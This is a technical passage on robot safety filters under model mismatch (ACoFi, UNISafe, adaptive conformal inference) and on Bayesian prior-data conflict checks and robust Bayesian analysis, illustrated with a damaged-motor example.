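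*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which adjusts a safety filter's threshold according to errors in the filter's own safety predictions. As Cao and Bansal describe it, ACoFi compares the value it gave an action with a second estimate, computed one step later from the state the robot has reached. If the first was higher, the filter was too optimistic and may need a stricter threshold. Because this comparison uses the new observation only through the learned value function, ACoFi gives no warning when a robot moves further than expected if the value function rates its new position at least as highly as it rated the action.

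Cao and Bansal demonstrated both weaknesses with a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories over ordinary ground, then added a slippery zone that multiplied its speed by 1.5. When the car entered the zone, UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across positions and headings showed no noticeable difference inside and outside the zone. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps because its second estimate indicated that the car was getting safer, and that car crashed too. The plain filter also failed, while Cao and Bansal's own filter steered the car away in time. The demonstration explains how the signals fail, but a single scenario can't establish how often they would.

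### Turning prediction error into caution

Cao and Bansal's method starts from the latent prediction error. At every step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. When the car entered the slippery zone, it travelled further per step than the world model predicted, so this error rose sharply.

The next task is to decide how much error to allow for. The filter draws a radius around its next forecast and sets the radius with adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. A miss is a step on which the error exceeds the radius. The user chooses a target miss rate, and the method keeps a working rate that starts at the target and changes after every step:

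New working rate = old working rate + step size × (target rate − miss)

Here `miss` is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. The new radius is a quantile of the errors so far. At a working rate of 0.2, about 80% of past errors fall below it, and a lower working rate gives a larger radius.

Cao and Bansal used a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, so each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the rate to zero, and the formula then makes the radius infinite. Their physical robot ran at 15 steps a second, so this would take a third of a second.

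Over a long run, the rule pushes the miss rate towards 20% whether the robot is healthy or damaged, so the miss rate is a poor alarm for a stale self-model. A radius that stays well above its nominal size is a better one, though choosing an alarm threshold for a signal that changes over time is itself a problem.

All latent states within the radius form the uncertainty set. The filter judges the proposed action by the lowest safety value in this set. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the forecast state has a value of 0.4. If the lowest value within a small radius is 0.3, the action goes ahead. If recent errors have enlarged the radius and the lowest value is now 0.1, the backup policy takes over.

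A very large radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so Cao and Bansal cap it. To set the cap for the simulated arm described below, they recorded 100 nominal trajectories and calculated the 90th percentile of the errors in each one. They then took the 95th percentile of those 100 values, which was 2.0. The filter starts at the cap, before it has any errors to learn from, and becomes less cautious if its forecasts prove accurate.

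The cap limits the response to severe changes. If damage raises the typical error to 6, the filter still searches only as far as 2. The search also allows for errors only in the next state, and the value function is still based on the old dynamics after that. If a robot's brakes have weakened, even the worst state in the set could get too high a value, because the value function was trained on futures in which the brakes worked.

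### Tests on a simulated and a physical arm

In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. They compared their own method with an unfiltered policy, the plain filter, UNISafe and ACoFi by counting successes, failures and incomplete attempts.

When the only errors were those left over from training, Cao and Bansal's method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then created two kinds of mismatch. In one, they doubled or halved the world model's time step of 0.1 seconds. In the other, they gave it camera images that were two or four steps old. Their method now had the most successes, and it failed far less often than the plain filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but many of its attempts were incomplete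 because it kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagreed so often because this task is much more complex than driving the car. Their method also left more attempts incomplete after the changes, because the original policy had not been trained to resume a task after an intervention.

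The physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes with each of the four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved.

| Condition | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | Many with all four filters |
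| Sudden forceful throw | Many with Cao and Bansal's method and UNISafe, few with the plain filter and ACoFi |
| Camera images ten steps old | Many with Cao and Bansal's method, at most half as many with any other filter |

UNISafe's results fit the earlier explanation of ensemble disagreement. A violent jerk is an unfamiliar action, and the networks disagreed about it. Old images look like ordinary images, so the networks agreed even though the forecasts were wrong. The factor of two in the last row comes from only 20 recorded failures per filter, so its exact size is uncertain. UNISafe also takes more computing time, about 40 milliseconds per step compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second.

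None of these tests damaged a robot. The slippery zone is a change in the surroundings, the forceful throw is an unusual action, and the altered time step is a fault in the model. Delayed images come closest to simulating a stale self-model, because the robot's sensing no longer works as it did in training. A car whose motor had become 1.5 times faster would produce the same kind of error as the car in the slippery zone, so the method should respond to damage too. For the same reason, the error alone can't show whether the robot or the floor has changed.

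### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the latent prediction error exceeds the capped radius. With the simulated arm's settings, the following holds with a probability of at least 95% for an episode of T steps:

Share of steps outside the radius ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

The 0.2 is the target miss rate, and the 0.1 allows for the steps in each nominal trajectory that may exceed the cap. The last term allows for the time the method takes to adapt. For an episode of 100 steps, the limit is 47%, so the errors could exceed the radius on nearly half the steps, including the few just before a collision, without violating the guarantee.

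The mathematical assurance also covers only prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. It requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the nominal ones, which roughly means that it could have come from the same batch. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own interventions can break this condition if the nominal data contain no recovery actions. Damage to the robot would generally break it as well. One part of the proof doesn't need the condition, but it applies to the uncapped radius, and the filter never searches beyond the cap. The assurance is therefore weakest after a change, which is when it is most needed.

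### Blind spots of prediction error

A robot gets no evidence about a motor it isn't using. If the robot with the damaged motor switched to the gait that hardly uses that motor, its forecasts could be accurate for weeks even though its estimate of the motor's gain was still wrong. Adding all the errors into one total can also hide a fault in a single part.

The encoder is another weak point. It infers the current latent state from both the forecast and the new image, so the two states that the filter compares aren't fully independent. It also learned from the old sensors' data, so a shifted camera could raise the error even when the body works perfectly. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition (2026)* instead uses a world model's surprise to reject readings from faulty sensors. That makes sense when the sensor is at fault, but a system that discards every surprising reading will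 also discard the evidence that its self-model is out of date.

### Why task performance warns late

When a controller corrects its own errors, a fault may not show in the results, as happened in the drones with 10% propeller damage. *EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026) compares a pretrained robot manipulation policy with a version that has added components to monitor the gap between predicted and actual states and correct the robot's actions. Both versions put a banana in a bowl on every attempt, but the original averaged 13.5 execution faults per attempt and took 25.6 seconds, while the modified version averaged 2.2 faults and took 9.3 seconds.

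Success rates are also slow to measure, because each attempt yields a single yes or no. Suppose damage lowers a robot's success rate from 95% to 80%. In 20 attempts, the damaged robot will fail about four times. A healthy one would fail four or more times in fewer than 2% of such batches, so four failures are reasonable evidence of a change, but the robot has to fail four times to produce it. Prediction error can be measured many times within one attempt. Task performance is still worth recording, since it helps show whether a mismatch matters. For example, a motor whose gain has fallen to 0.85 produces a prediction error, but the robot's choice of gait is still right.

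### What to record before deployment

Prediction error is hard to interpret without a baseline from the healthy robot, which must be recorded before any damage occurs. The recordings should cover the tasks, speeds, loads, surfaces and battery levels that the robot will meet in use. Otherwise, a condition missing from the baseline, such as a muddy field, can look like a fault. The recordings should also include the backup policy's recovery actions, which Cao and Bansal identify as a possible gap. It also helps to record a short routine that moves every joint, because an operator can repeat it later to test parts that the current task doesn't use.

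Engineers should keep these recordings out of the model's training data, since a model usually makes smaller errors on data it was trained on. They also need to store whole trajectories, because successive steps resemble one another, so a thousand steps from one run are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate runs. Seo and colleagues' rule for setting a threshold needs at least 19 trajectories for a false-alarm rate of 5% per trajectory, and at least 99 for 1%.

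Each recording needs a note of the parts, software and model version in use. Raw commands and sensor readings are worth storing alongside the computed errors, because latent distances have no fixed unit. Cao and Bansal's caps of 2.0 for the simulated arm and 4.5 for the physical one, for example, can't be compared. If the engineers later retrain the world model, they can run the new version on the old recordings and compute a new baseline, provided the robot hasn't changed.

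## Testing new data against the old prior

Even a healthy robot's forecasts are inexact, so an engineer who finds a mismatch must decide whether it is too large to be noise. If the old belief is a prior distribution, a check for prior-data conflict can help. It gives a p-value, the probability of data at least as surprising as the observed data if the assumptions under test are right.

### Testing the prior and likelihood together

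The statistician George Box proposed the basic method in 1980, comparing the observed data with the prior predictive distribution. His p-value is the probability that a data set drawn from this distribution has a density no higher than that of the observed data. When the assumptions hold, these p-values are uniformly distributed, so a value below 0.05 occurs 5% of the time (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013, *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*).

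The prior predictive distribution depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so Box's check can't separate a fault in one from a fault in the other. For example, two motors might each be modelled with the earlier prior, a gain of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and reading noise of 0.2. The first has lost 40% of its gain and gives readings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The second has a slipping gear and gives readings of 1.4, 0.6, 1.4 and 0.6. Box's p-value is 0.004 for the first motor and 0.003 for the second. But only the first robot has a wrong belief about its gain, because the second motor's readings still average 1.0.

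### Checking the likelihood first

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, split the problem in two using a minimal sufficient statistic, T. A statistic is sufficient if, under the assumed model, it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity, and minimal if it keeps no more than that requires. For a motor with known noise, T is the average of the readings, so readings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 lead to the same posterior as four readings of 0.6.

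The joint distribution of the gain and the readings then splits into three factors:

p(gain, readings) = p(T) × p(gain | T) × p(readings | T)

The first factor, p(T), is the prior predictive distribution of the average, and an engineer can use it to test the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) explains that this test should use only T because the other details of the data don't affect the likelihood, so they can't affect whether it conflicts with the prior. The middle factor is the posterior. The last factor, p(readings | T), describes how the readings scatter around their average. It involves neither the gain nor the prior, so an engineer can use it to test the likelihood alone.

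To test the motor's likelihood, an engineer can add up the squared distances between the readings and their average, then divide by the noise variance. For four readings, noise alone gives a result of 3 on average. The damaged motor gives 2.5, which is unremarkable. The slipping gear gives 16, which noise would equal or exceed about one time in 900. If the likelihood passes, the engineer tests the prior:

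p = P(m(T_new) ≤ m(T_observed))

Here m is the prior predictive density of T, and T_new is a random draw from that distribution.

| Four readings | Box's check | Likelihood check | Prior check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 (lost gain) | 0.004 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
| 1.4, 0.6, 1.4, 0.6 (slipping gear) | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2 (slipping gear, low average) | 0.000009 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

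The order of the checks matters for the motor in the last row. Its average is the same as the damaged motor's, so the prior check gives the same result for both. An engineer who ran only that check would replace the prior, and the robot would become confident in a constant gain of about 0.6, which its motor never has. Evans and Moshonov also point out that the two failures need different remedies, because enough data can overcome a bad prior but only changing the model can fix a bad likelihood.

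The likelihood check can miss an error that shifts every reading equally, such as one caused by mud, because the scatter stays the same. The error then makes the prior fail the next check instead. A single reading has no scatter, so it can't test this likelihood.

### The p-values for the damaged motor

Because the motor's prior and noise are both normal, the prior check reduces to a short formula:

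p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|average − prior mean| / √(prior variance + noise variance / n))]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and n is the number of readings. The formula counts gains that are too high as well as too low, so its results are twice the one-sided probabilities given earlier for the same motor. With readings that average 0.6, it gives:

| Standard deviation of prior | Readings | Distance from prior mean, in predictive standard deviations | p-value |
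|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 3.58 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The last row shows no conflict, even though the motor is just as damaged. The wide prior in this row already allowed for a gain of 0.6, and after four readings the robot estimates the gain at 0.615. So a high p-value means that the old belief is compatible with the data, not that the motor is unchanged.

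Giving every robot a wide prior has drawbacks. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior just to avoid conflict, because this biases the analysis. A very wide prior also makes the check nearly useless, since almost any data will look plausible, and the robot can't use it to predict much about its first steps.

The engineer should keep a copy of the prior from before the suspected change. If the robot gets four readings of 0.6 and tests each one against a belief updated on the earlier readings, the p-values are 0.05, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. The evidence seems to weaken as it accumulates because the earlier low readings have already lowered the belief. Testing the average of all four readings against the saved prior gives a p-value of 0.0003. Repeated testing as readings arrive also raises the number of false alarms, which needs separate treatment.

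### Measuring how far the belief moved

Nott and colleagues base their check on how much the data change the robot's belief. They measure the change with a divergence, a number that is zero when the prior and posterior are identical and grows as they move apart. One choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = ∫ p(gain | data) × log[p(gain | data) / p(gain)] d(gain)

The formula takes the logarithm of how much more or less plausible each gain has become, and averages it over the posterior. The p-value is the probability that data drawn from the prior predictive distribution would change the belief at least as much:

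p = P(KL_new ≥ KL_observed)

Comparing the divergence with the prior predictive distribution is essential because a large change in belief can be normal. A robot that knows little should learn a lot from its first readings. With the narrow prior, four readings averaging 0.6 give a divergence of 1.29, far above the expected 0.11. With the wide prior, the divergence is larger, at 1.44, but below the expected 1.63.

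In this example, the divergence check gives exactly the same p-values as Evans and Moshonov's check. The width of the posterior doesn't depend on the readings, so the divergence varies only with how far the mean moves. Under the narrow prior, the mean moves a fifth of the way from 1.0 to the average of the four readings. An average further from 1.0 therefore gives a larger divergence and a lower predictive density, so both checks rank possible data sets in the same order. Nott and colleagues show that this holds for all the Rényi divergences, a family that includes Kullback-Leibler.

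The two checks can differ elsewhere, partly because a minimal sufficient statistic isn't unique. An engineer could store the exponential of the average instead of the average without losing information. But this stretches the scale unevenly and changes the density at each point. With the wide prior, the switch raises Evans and Moshonov's p-value from 0.43 to 0.81. The divergence check doesn't have this problem, because it uses the data only through the posterior, which is the same for either statistic. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) describes a corrected version of Evans and Moshonov's check that also avoids the problem.

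The divergence check can indicate a conflict even with a uniform prior, which Nott and colleagues admit seems strange. Suppose a robot starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then succeeds in all 100 of its attempts. Evans and Moshonov's check gives a p-value of 1, since every number of successes is equally probable under this prior. One version of the divergence check, which uses the largest increase in plausibility instead of the average, gives 2/101, or about 0.02. Nott and colleagues trace the conflict to a link between their check and Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for expressing little prior knowledge, which puts more weight near 0 and 100% than a uniform prior does.

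### What unlimited data would show

As readings accumulate, the noise in their average disappears and Evans and Moshonov's p-value approaches a limit:

p → P(prior density at a random draw ≤ prior density at the true value)

where the random draw comes from the prior. The limit measures how far out in the prior's tail the truth lies. The divergence check has a similar limit, with an adjustment for how informative the data are at each possible value. For the motor, the adjustment makes no difference, and both limits equal 2 × [1 − Φ(distance from the prior mean / prior standard deviation)].

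With the narrow prior, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ for a gain of 0.6, 0.003 for a gain of 0.85 and 0.32 for a gain of 0.95. Even after a million readings of a motor with a gain of 0.95, the check would report no conflict, because the prior allowed for a gain that far from 1.0. An ordinary significance test of whether the gain is exactly 1.0 would reject the old value after far fewer readings.

### Finding the faulty part of a prior

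Many self-models have layers. Suppose a robot has four motors on one battery. Its self-model assumes that the motors share a common gain level of about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that each motor differs from this level with a standard deviation of 0.03. Evans and Moshonov would first test the differences between the motors, given their overall average. If the differences pass, they would test the overall average against the prior for the common level.

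The results below assume 16 readings from each motor, with the same noise as before.

| Average for each motor | Check on differences | Check on common level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0.80, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the motors still match each other, but their common level has fallen, as it might with a weak battery. In the second, one motor no longer matches the others. A single check on all four averages would flag both cases but not distinguish between them.

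Nott and colleagues developed a layered version of the divergence check and applied it to deaths after complex children's surgery at 12 hospitals. One of them, the Bristol Royal Infirmary, had been the subject of a public inquiry into excess deaths. The model assumed that death rates varied between hospitals around a common level. Bristol's p-value was 0.010, and the next lowest was 0.173, for Oxford. When Nott and colleagues left each hospital's own data out of the estimates it was compared with, Bristol's p-value fell to 0.002. Including an unusual hospital's data increases the estimated variation between hospitals, which makes that hospital look less unusual. A robot would have the same problem if it used a damaged motor's readings to estimate how much its motors normally differ.

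Testing 12 hospitals also makes it more likely that at least one will look unusual by chance. If all the hospitals fitted the model and the tests were independent, at least one p-value of 0.010 or lower would occur about 11% of the time, and one of 0.002 or lower about 2% of the time. Bristol was already under suspicion, so its result is harder to dismiss as the most extreme of 12. A robot that tests dozens of joints, with no prior reason to suspect any of them, needs a stricter threshold.

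### Comparing sources of evidence

Presanis and colleagues extended conflict checks to models that combine many kinds of evidence. They draw the model as a directed acyclic graph, in which each quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. To test a node, they split it into two copies and give each copy part of the evidence. They then calculate a posterior for each copy and check whether the difference between them could plausibly be zero:

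c = 2 × min[P(difference > 0), P(difference < 0)]

For the damaged motor, one copy of the gain has the old prior, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The other uses only the four new readings, which give a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between them has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.112, so c is 0.0003, the same as the earlier p-values.

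Node-splitting can also compare two sources of data without involving a prior. Suppose a robot's joint sensor implies a motor gain of 0.6 and its camera implies 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then c is 0.013, so the two estimates probably conflict. Presanis and colleagues did something similar with 12 sources of data on HIV among women at prenatal clinics, comparing what each source implied with what the other 11 implied.

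Such a comparison doesn't show which side is wrong. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) presents a newer method for models of this kind and recommends using its conflict probabilities to compare parts of a model with each other. Even then, finding which part is faulty and why often takes further investigation.

For a quantity with only a few possible values, Presanis and colleagues calculate c, the probability that the two copies agree. This probability needs different thresholds, as their medical test example shows. If the test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, a positive result gives c = 0.1 + 0.8 × the share of people with the disease, so c can't fall below 0.1 however rare the disease is. A robot with an equally accurate fault detector could therefore never flag a conflict at a threshold of 0.05, even if its prior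 probability of a fault was almost zero.

### Why posterior predictive checks are too lenient

A posterior predictive check compares the data with what the model predicts after learning from those same data. It is popular because it works even with priors too vague to give a prior predictive distribution. But it uses the data twice, once to update the belief and once to test it, and the update has already brought the predictions closer to the data.

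After four readings averaging 0.6, the robot with the narrow prior estimates the gain at about 0.92. It predicts that the average of another four readings would also be about 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.0035, ten times as large as the 0.0003 from the prior check. After 1,000 readings it is 0.48 because the updated belief fits the data well, but it doesn't show how wrong the old belief was. Presanis and colleagues describe the check as a test of the model against the data, not of the prior.

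Statisticians have developed corrected versions, some of which remove the tested information from the data before updating. These can be hard to compute. A simpler approach is to update on some of the readings and test on the rest. A robot with a saved copy of its old prior can avoid the problem altogether by using the prior predictive check.

### What a p-value doesn't measure

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change, and it doesn't reflect the consequences of that change. The robot in the earlier example should switch gaits only if its motor's gain falls below 0.8. The table shows how often the prior check with the narrow prior would give a p-value below 0.05.

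| True gain | 1 reading | 4 readings | 16 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 4% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 0.85 (harmless) | 10% | 24% | 59% |
| 0.75 (harmful) | 22% | 62% | 99% |
| 0.6 (harmful) | 49% | 96% | nearly 100% |

With one reading, the check misses a 40% loss of gain about half the time. With 16, it usually flags a drop to 0.85, even though that shouldn't change what the robot does. With unlimited readings, it would flag every gain below about 0.90. The rates in the top row are below 5% because 5% is the average over all the gains the prior allows, not the rate for a gain of exactly 1.0.

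The narrower the prior, the smaller the change the check will eventually flag. If long experience had narrowed the prior's standard deviation to 0.01, the p-value for a gain of 0.97 would approach 0.003. Other tests can flag trivial differences too. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, describe a test of whether blood type was related to stomach disease among 8,766 people. The p-value was below 0.00005, but the estimated probabilities differed by at most 0.012 from those expected if the two were unrelated. They recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference must be to matter.

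For the robot, that means also estimating, after the check, the probability that the gain is below 0.8. Suppose 16 readings average 0.85. The p-value is 0.03, which indicates some conflict with the prior, but the new readings alone give only a 16% probability that the gain is below 0.8. With four readings averaging 0.6, that probability is 98%. Evans and Moshonov also treat whether a conflict exists and whether its effects can be ignored as separate questions. Answering the second in general requires measuring how much the conclusions change with the prior.

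The 0.05 threshold is also arbitrary. A single reading of 0.6 gives a p-value of 0.052 and one of 0.595 gives 0.0495, though the two are almost identical evidence. Nott and colleagues stress that their p-values measure surprise, not evidence. One way to avoid a sharp cutoff is to report the S-value, −log₂(p), which expresses surprise in bits. A single reading of 0.6 gives about 4 bits, roughly as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin, and four such readings give 11.5 bits.

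### Computing the checks for complex models

Few self-models are as simple as one normal distribution. For example, a simulator of a leg on loose gravel can generate realistic readings, but there may be no way to write down the probability of a particular reading. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) notes that a conflict check is still usable in such cases if it needs only simulated data and never evaluates the likelihood.

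Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use neural networks to do this quickly. They draw parameter values from the prior, simulate data for each one, and reduce each data set to a few summary statistics, S. One network learns to estimate the posterior from S, and another learns the probability of S for any parameter value. Rearranging Bayes' rule then gives the prior predictive density:

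p(S) = p(parameters) × p(S | parameters) / p(parameters | S)

In theory, any parameter values give the same result, but the networks are approximate, so the method averages the logarithm of the result over many values. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose density is no higher than that of the observed data. Training takes time, but the trained networks can then quickly process the thousands of data sets the check requires.

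The choice of summary statistics determines which faults the check can find. Wang and colleagues tested five counts, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, against a Poisson model, which requires the mean and variance to be equal. The counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. Using a range of priors rather than one, they first summarised the data by the mean alone, and the check found no conflict, with a probability of 0.998. They then chose a new range of priors that fitted the variance and tested whether the mean was consistent with it. The p-values for the two priors that define the range were 0.003 and 0.039, which showed that the model was faulty. In a more realistic test, they used 24 summary statistics from the movements of 66 toads. The movements over one day and over two days conflicted, with p-values below 0.001.

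Neural checks may be least accurate when new data conflict with the prior. The networks train on data simulated from the prior, so they have few training examples that resemble the conflicting data. In the Poisson example, Wang and colleagues found that one of their posterior approximations was unreliable when they used only the variance, the summary that fitted the original priors worst. The number of simulations also limits how small a p-value the method can measure. With 1,000 simulated data sets, a true p-value of 0.0003 would usually be estimated as zero.

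*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) still uses the 2006 check, but gives a lower bound on its p-value that is often easier to calculate. If the bound is large, there is no conflict and the full calculation is unnecessary. The bound doesn't help with the motor, because it is always zero for normal readings with known noise.

*bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents free software that calculates Box's p-value, the S-value and three related measures for simple models. Penn designed it for clinical trials, but the same formulas apply to a motor. With the narrow prior and four readings averaging 0.6, they again give 0.0003. Penn cautions that all five measures depend on the same distance between prior and data, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence.

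By default, the software treats both the prior and the data as normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation for a robot's success rate. Suppose a robot's prior for its success rate has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2%, and the robot then fails four of 20 attempts. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.10, while an exact calculation gives 0.025. The software's exact option for this type of data is worth using when success rates are close to 100%.

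Penn has not yet measured how often these checks raise a false alarm. An engineer can measure this rate by running the check on recordings of the healthy robot that were not used to set the prior. If many more than 5% of these recordings give p-values below 0.05, the prior is probably too narrow or the noise is larger than assumed, and the check needs correcting before anyone uses it to detect damage.

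## Measuring how far conclusions depend on the prior

After four readings averaging 0.6, the robot with the damaged motor still estimates the gain at 0.92. It would change gait only if the estimate fell below 0.8, so it keeps relying on the motor. The conflict check's p-value of 0.0003 is a good reason to doubt the prior behind that estimate, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable prior would have made the robot change gait. To find out, an engineer has to change the prior and redo the calculation.

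Robust Bayesian analysis systematically measures how far conclusions depend on the prior. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, the statistician James O. Berger defines it as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs". The engineer replaces the single prior with a set of priors, updates each one on the same data, and reports the lowest and highest answers. If the range is narrow, the choice of prior within the set hardly affects the answer.

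### Contamination classes

One way to build the set is to keep the old prior but admit that it may be partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied priors of this form:

Prior = (1 − ε) × old prior + ε × q

Here q, the contamination, can be any distribution from a chosen class, and ε is how much error the engineer thinks the old prior could contain. For a self-model, ε can be the probability that the system has changed since it learned the prior, and q can be what one would believe about its gain if it had changed. A contaminated prior is at most ε away from the old one in total variation distance, which is the measure used in the earlier bound on lost reward.

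A small ε can still have a large effect. Suppose ε is 0.1 and q can be any distribution. If four readings average 1.0, the estimated gain stays between 0.993 and 1.007, but if they average 0.6, it can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.92. The lowest estimate comes from a q that puts all its weight on a gain of about 0.40. An average of 0.6 is about 90 times as probable with that gain as under the old prior, so q's share rises from a tenth of the prior to about nine-tenths of the posterior.

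The probability of an event, such as a gain below 0.8, has a similar range. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give formulas for it that go back to work by Peter Huber in 1973:

Lowest probability = P / (1 + k × R_out)

Highest probability = (P + k × R_in) / (1 + k × R_in)

P is the event's posterior probability under the old prior, and k is ε / (1 − ε). R_in is the probability density of the data at the best-fitting gain inside the event, divided by the data's prior predictive density. R_out is the same ratio for the best-fitting gain outside the event. For the damaged motor, P is 0.0036, R_in is 673 and R_out is 91. With ε at 0.1, the probability that the gain is below 0.8 ranges from 0.03% to 98.7%. If the readings had averaged 1.0, it would range from almost zero to 1.7%.

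### Classes that are too wide or too narrow

Allowing any q admits some odd priors, so statisticians often restrict q's shape. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, required the contaminated prior to have a single peak in the same place as the old prior's. In one example, the old prior had a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and a single reading had a noise variance of 1. With ε at 0.1 and a reading of 1, the probability of the usual 95% interval ranged only from 94.5% to 95.1%. With a reading of 3, it ranged from 86.1% to 96.3%. A reading of 3 has a conflict p-value of about 0.08, so a check at the 0.05 level would not have flagged it, even though the answer had begun to depend on the prior.

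The choice of class makes a large difference for the damaged motor:

| Contamination allowed, with ε = 0.1 | Estimated gain if readings average 1.0 | Estimated gain if readings average 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | 0.993 to 1.007 | 0.45 to 0.92 |
| Any symmetric distribution with a single peak at 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 to 0.92 |
| Normal, mean 1.0, standard deviation at most 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.916 to 0.922 |

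The last class is too narrow because none of its priors gives a gain of 0.6 a realistic chance. They all produce nearly the same wrong estimate, much like the five networks trained on the healthy motor. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, warns that classes with only a few adjustable parameters are easy to compute and explain but may not allow enough variation.

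The first class is arguably too wide, because it includes the prior that a changed motor must have a gain of exactly 0.40, which no engineer would have believed before seeing the readings. Even wider classes can make the analysis useless. Pericchi notes that if the set contains every possible distribution, the posterior probability usually ranges from 0 to 1. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) reports a related result for classes that fix a finite number of the prior's features, such as its mean and variance, and leave everything else free. Under general conditions, the posterior range for these classes is as wide as possible. The symmetric class in the middle row avoids both problems here, because it allows for large changes but only by spreading its probability over many gains.

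### Why some sets of priors ignore a conflict

Imprecise probability is a branch of statistics that represents beliefs as ranges of probabilities, where a wider range means less knowledge. The range should therefore widen when the prior and the data conflict. Walter and Augustin (2009) showed in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* that this does not happen in several established models built from sets of conjugate priors.

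The cause is the prior's strength, the number of readings it is worth, which is 16 for the motor. Suppose an engineer is unsure of the prior mean but keeps the strength fixed at n₀. Walter and Coolen give the width of the range for the updated estimate after n observations:

Width = n₀ × (highest prior mean − lowest prior mean) / (n₀ + n)

They derive the formula for success rates, but it also holds for the motor. It doesn't include the values of the readings, so those values don't affect the width of the range of estimates. With prior means from 0.95 to 1.05 and a prior strength of 16, four readings averaging 1.0 give estimates from 0.96 to 1.04, and four averaging 0.6 give estimates from 0.88 to 0.96. Both ranges are 0.08 wide.

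Walter and Augustin's solution is to vary the strength as well. The first formula then uses the highest strength in the set, and the width gains a second term:

Extra width = gap × n × (highest strength − lowest strength) / [(lowest strength + n) × (highest strength + n)]

The gap is the distance from the average of the data to the nearest prior mean in the set. Even if the prior's strength can be anything from 1 to 16, readings that average 1.0 give a narrow range of estimates, from 0.96 to 1.04, because the gap is zero. Readings that average 0.6 have a gap of 0.35, and the estimates range from 0.67 to 0.96. The priors in this set differ in how much weight they give the old experience, and this matters only when the new readings depart from that experience.

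Walter and Coolen later designed a more complicated, roughly boat-shaped set, which also narrows the range further when the data agree especially well with the prior. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) applies sets of varying strength to the lifetimes of components, which an engineer may have to estimate from only a few failures.

### Power-scaling

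Complex self-models rarely have such formulas. The engineer usually has a few thousand draws from one posterior, and refitting the model for every prior in a set could take days. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues offer a faster test in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2023). They raise the prior to a power α, which weakens it if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1, and see how the posterior changes. They then do the same to the likelihood, which is like having fewer or more observations.

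For a normal prior, α simply multiplies the precision. The damaged motor gives these estimates:

| α | Estimated gain, prior scaled | Estimated gain, likelihood scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

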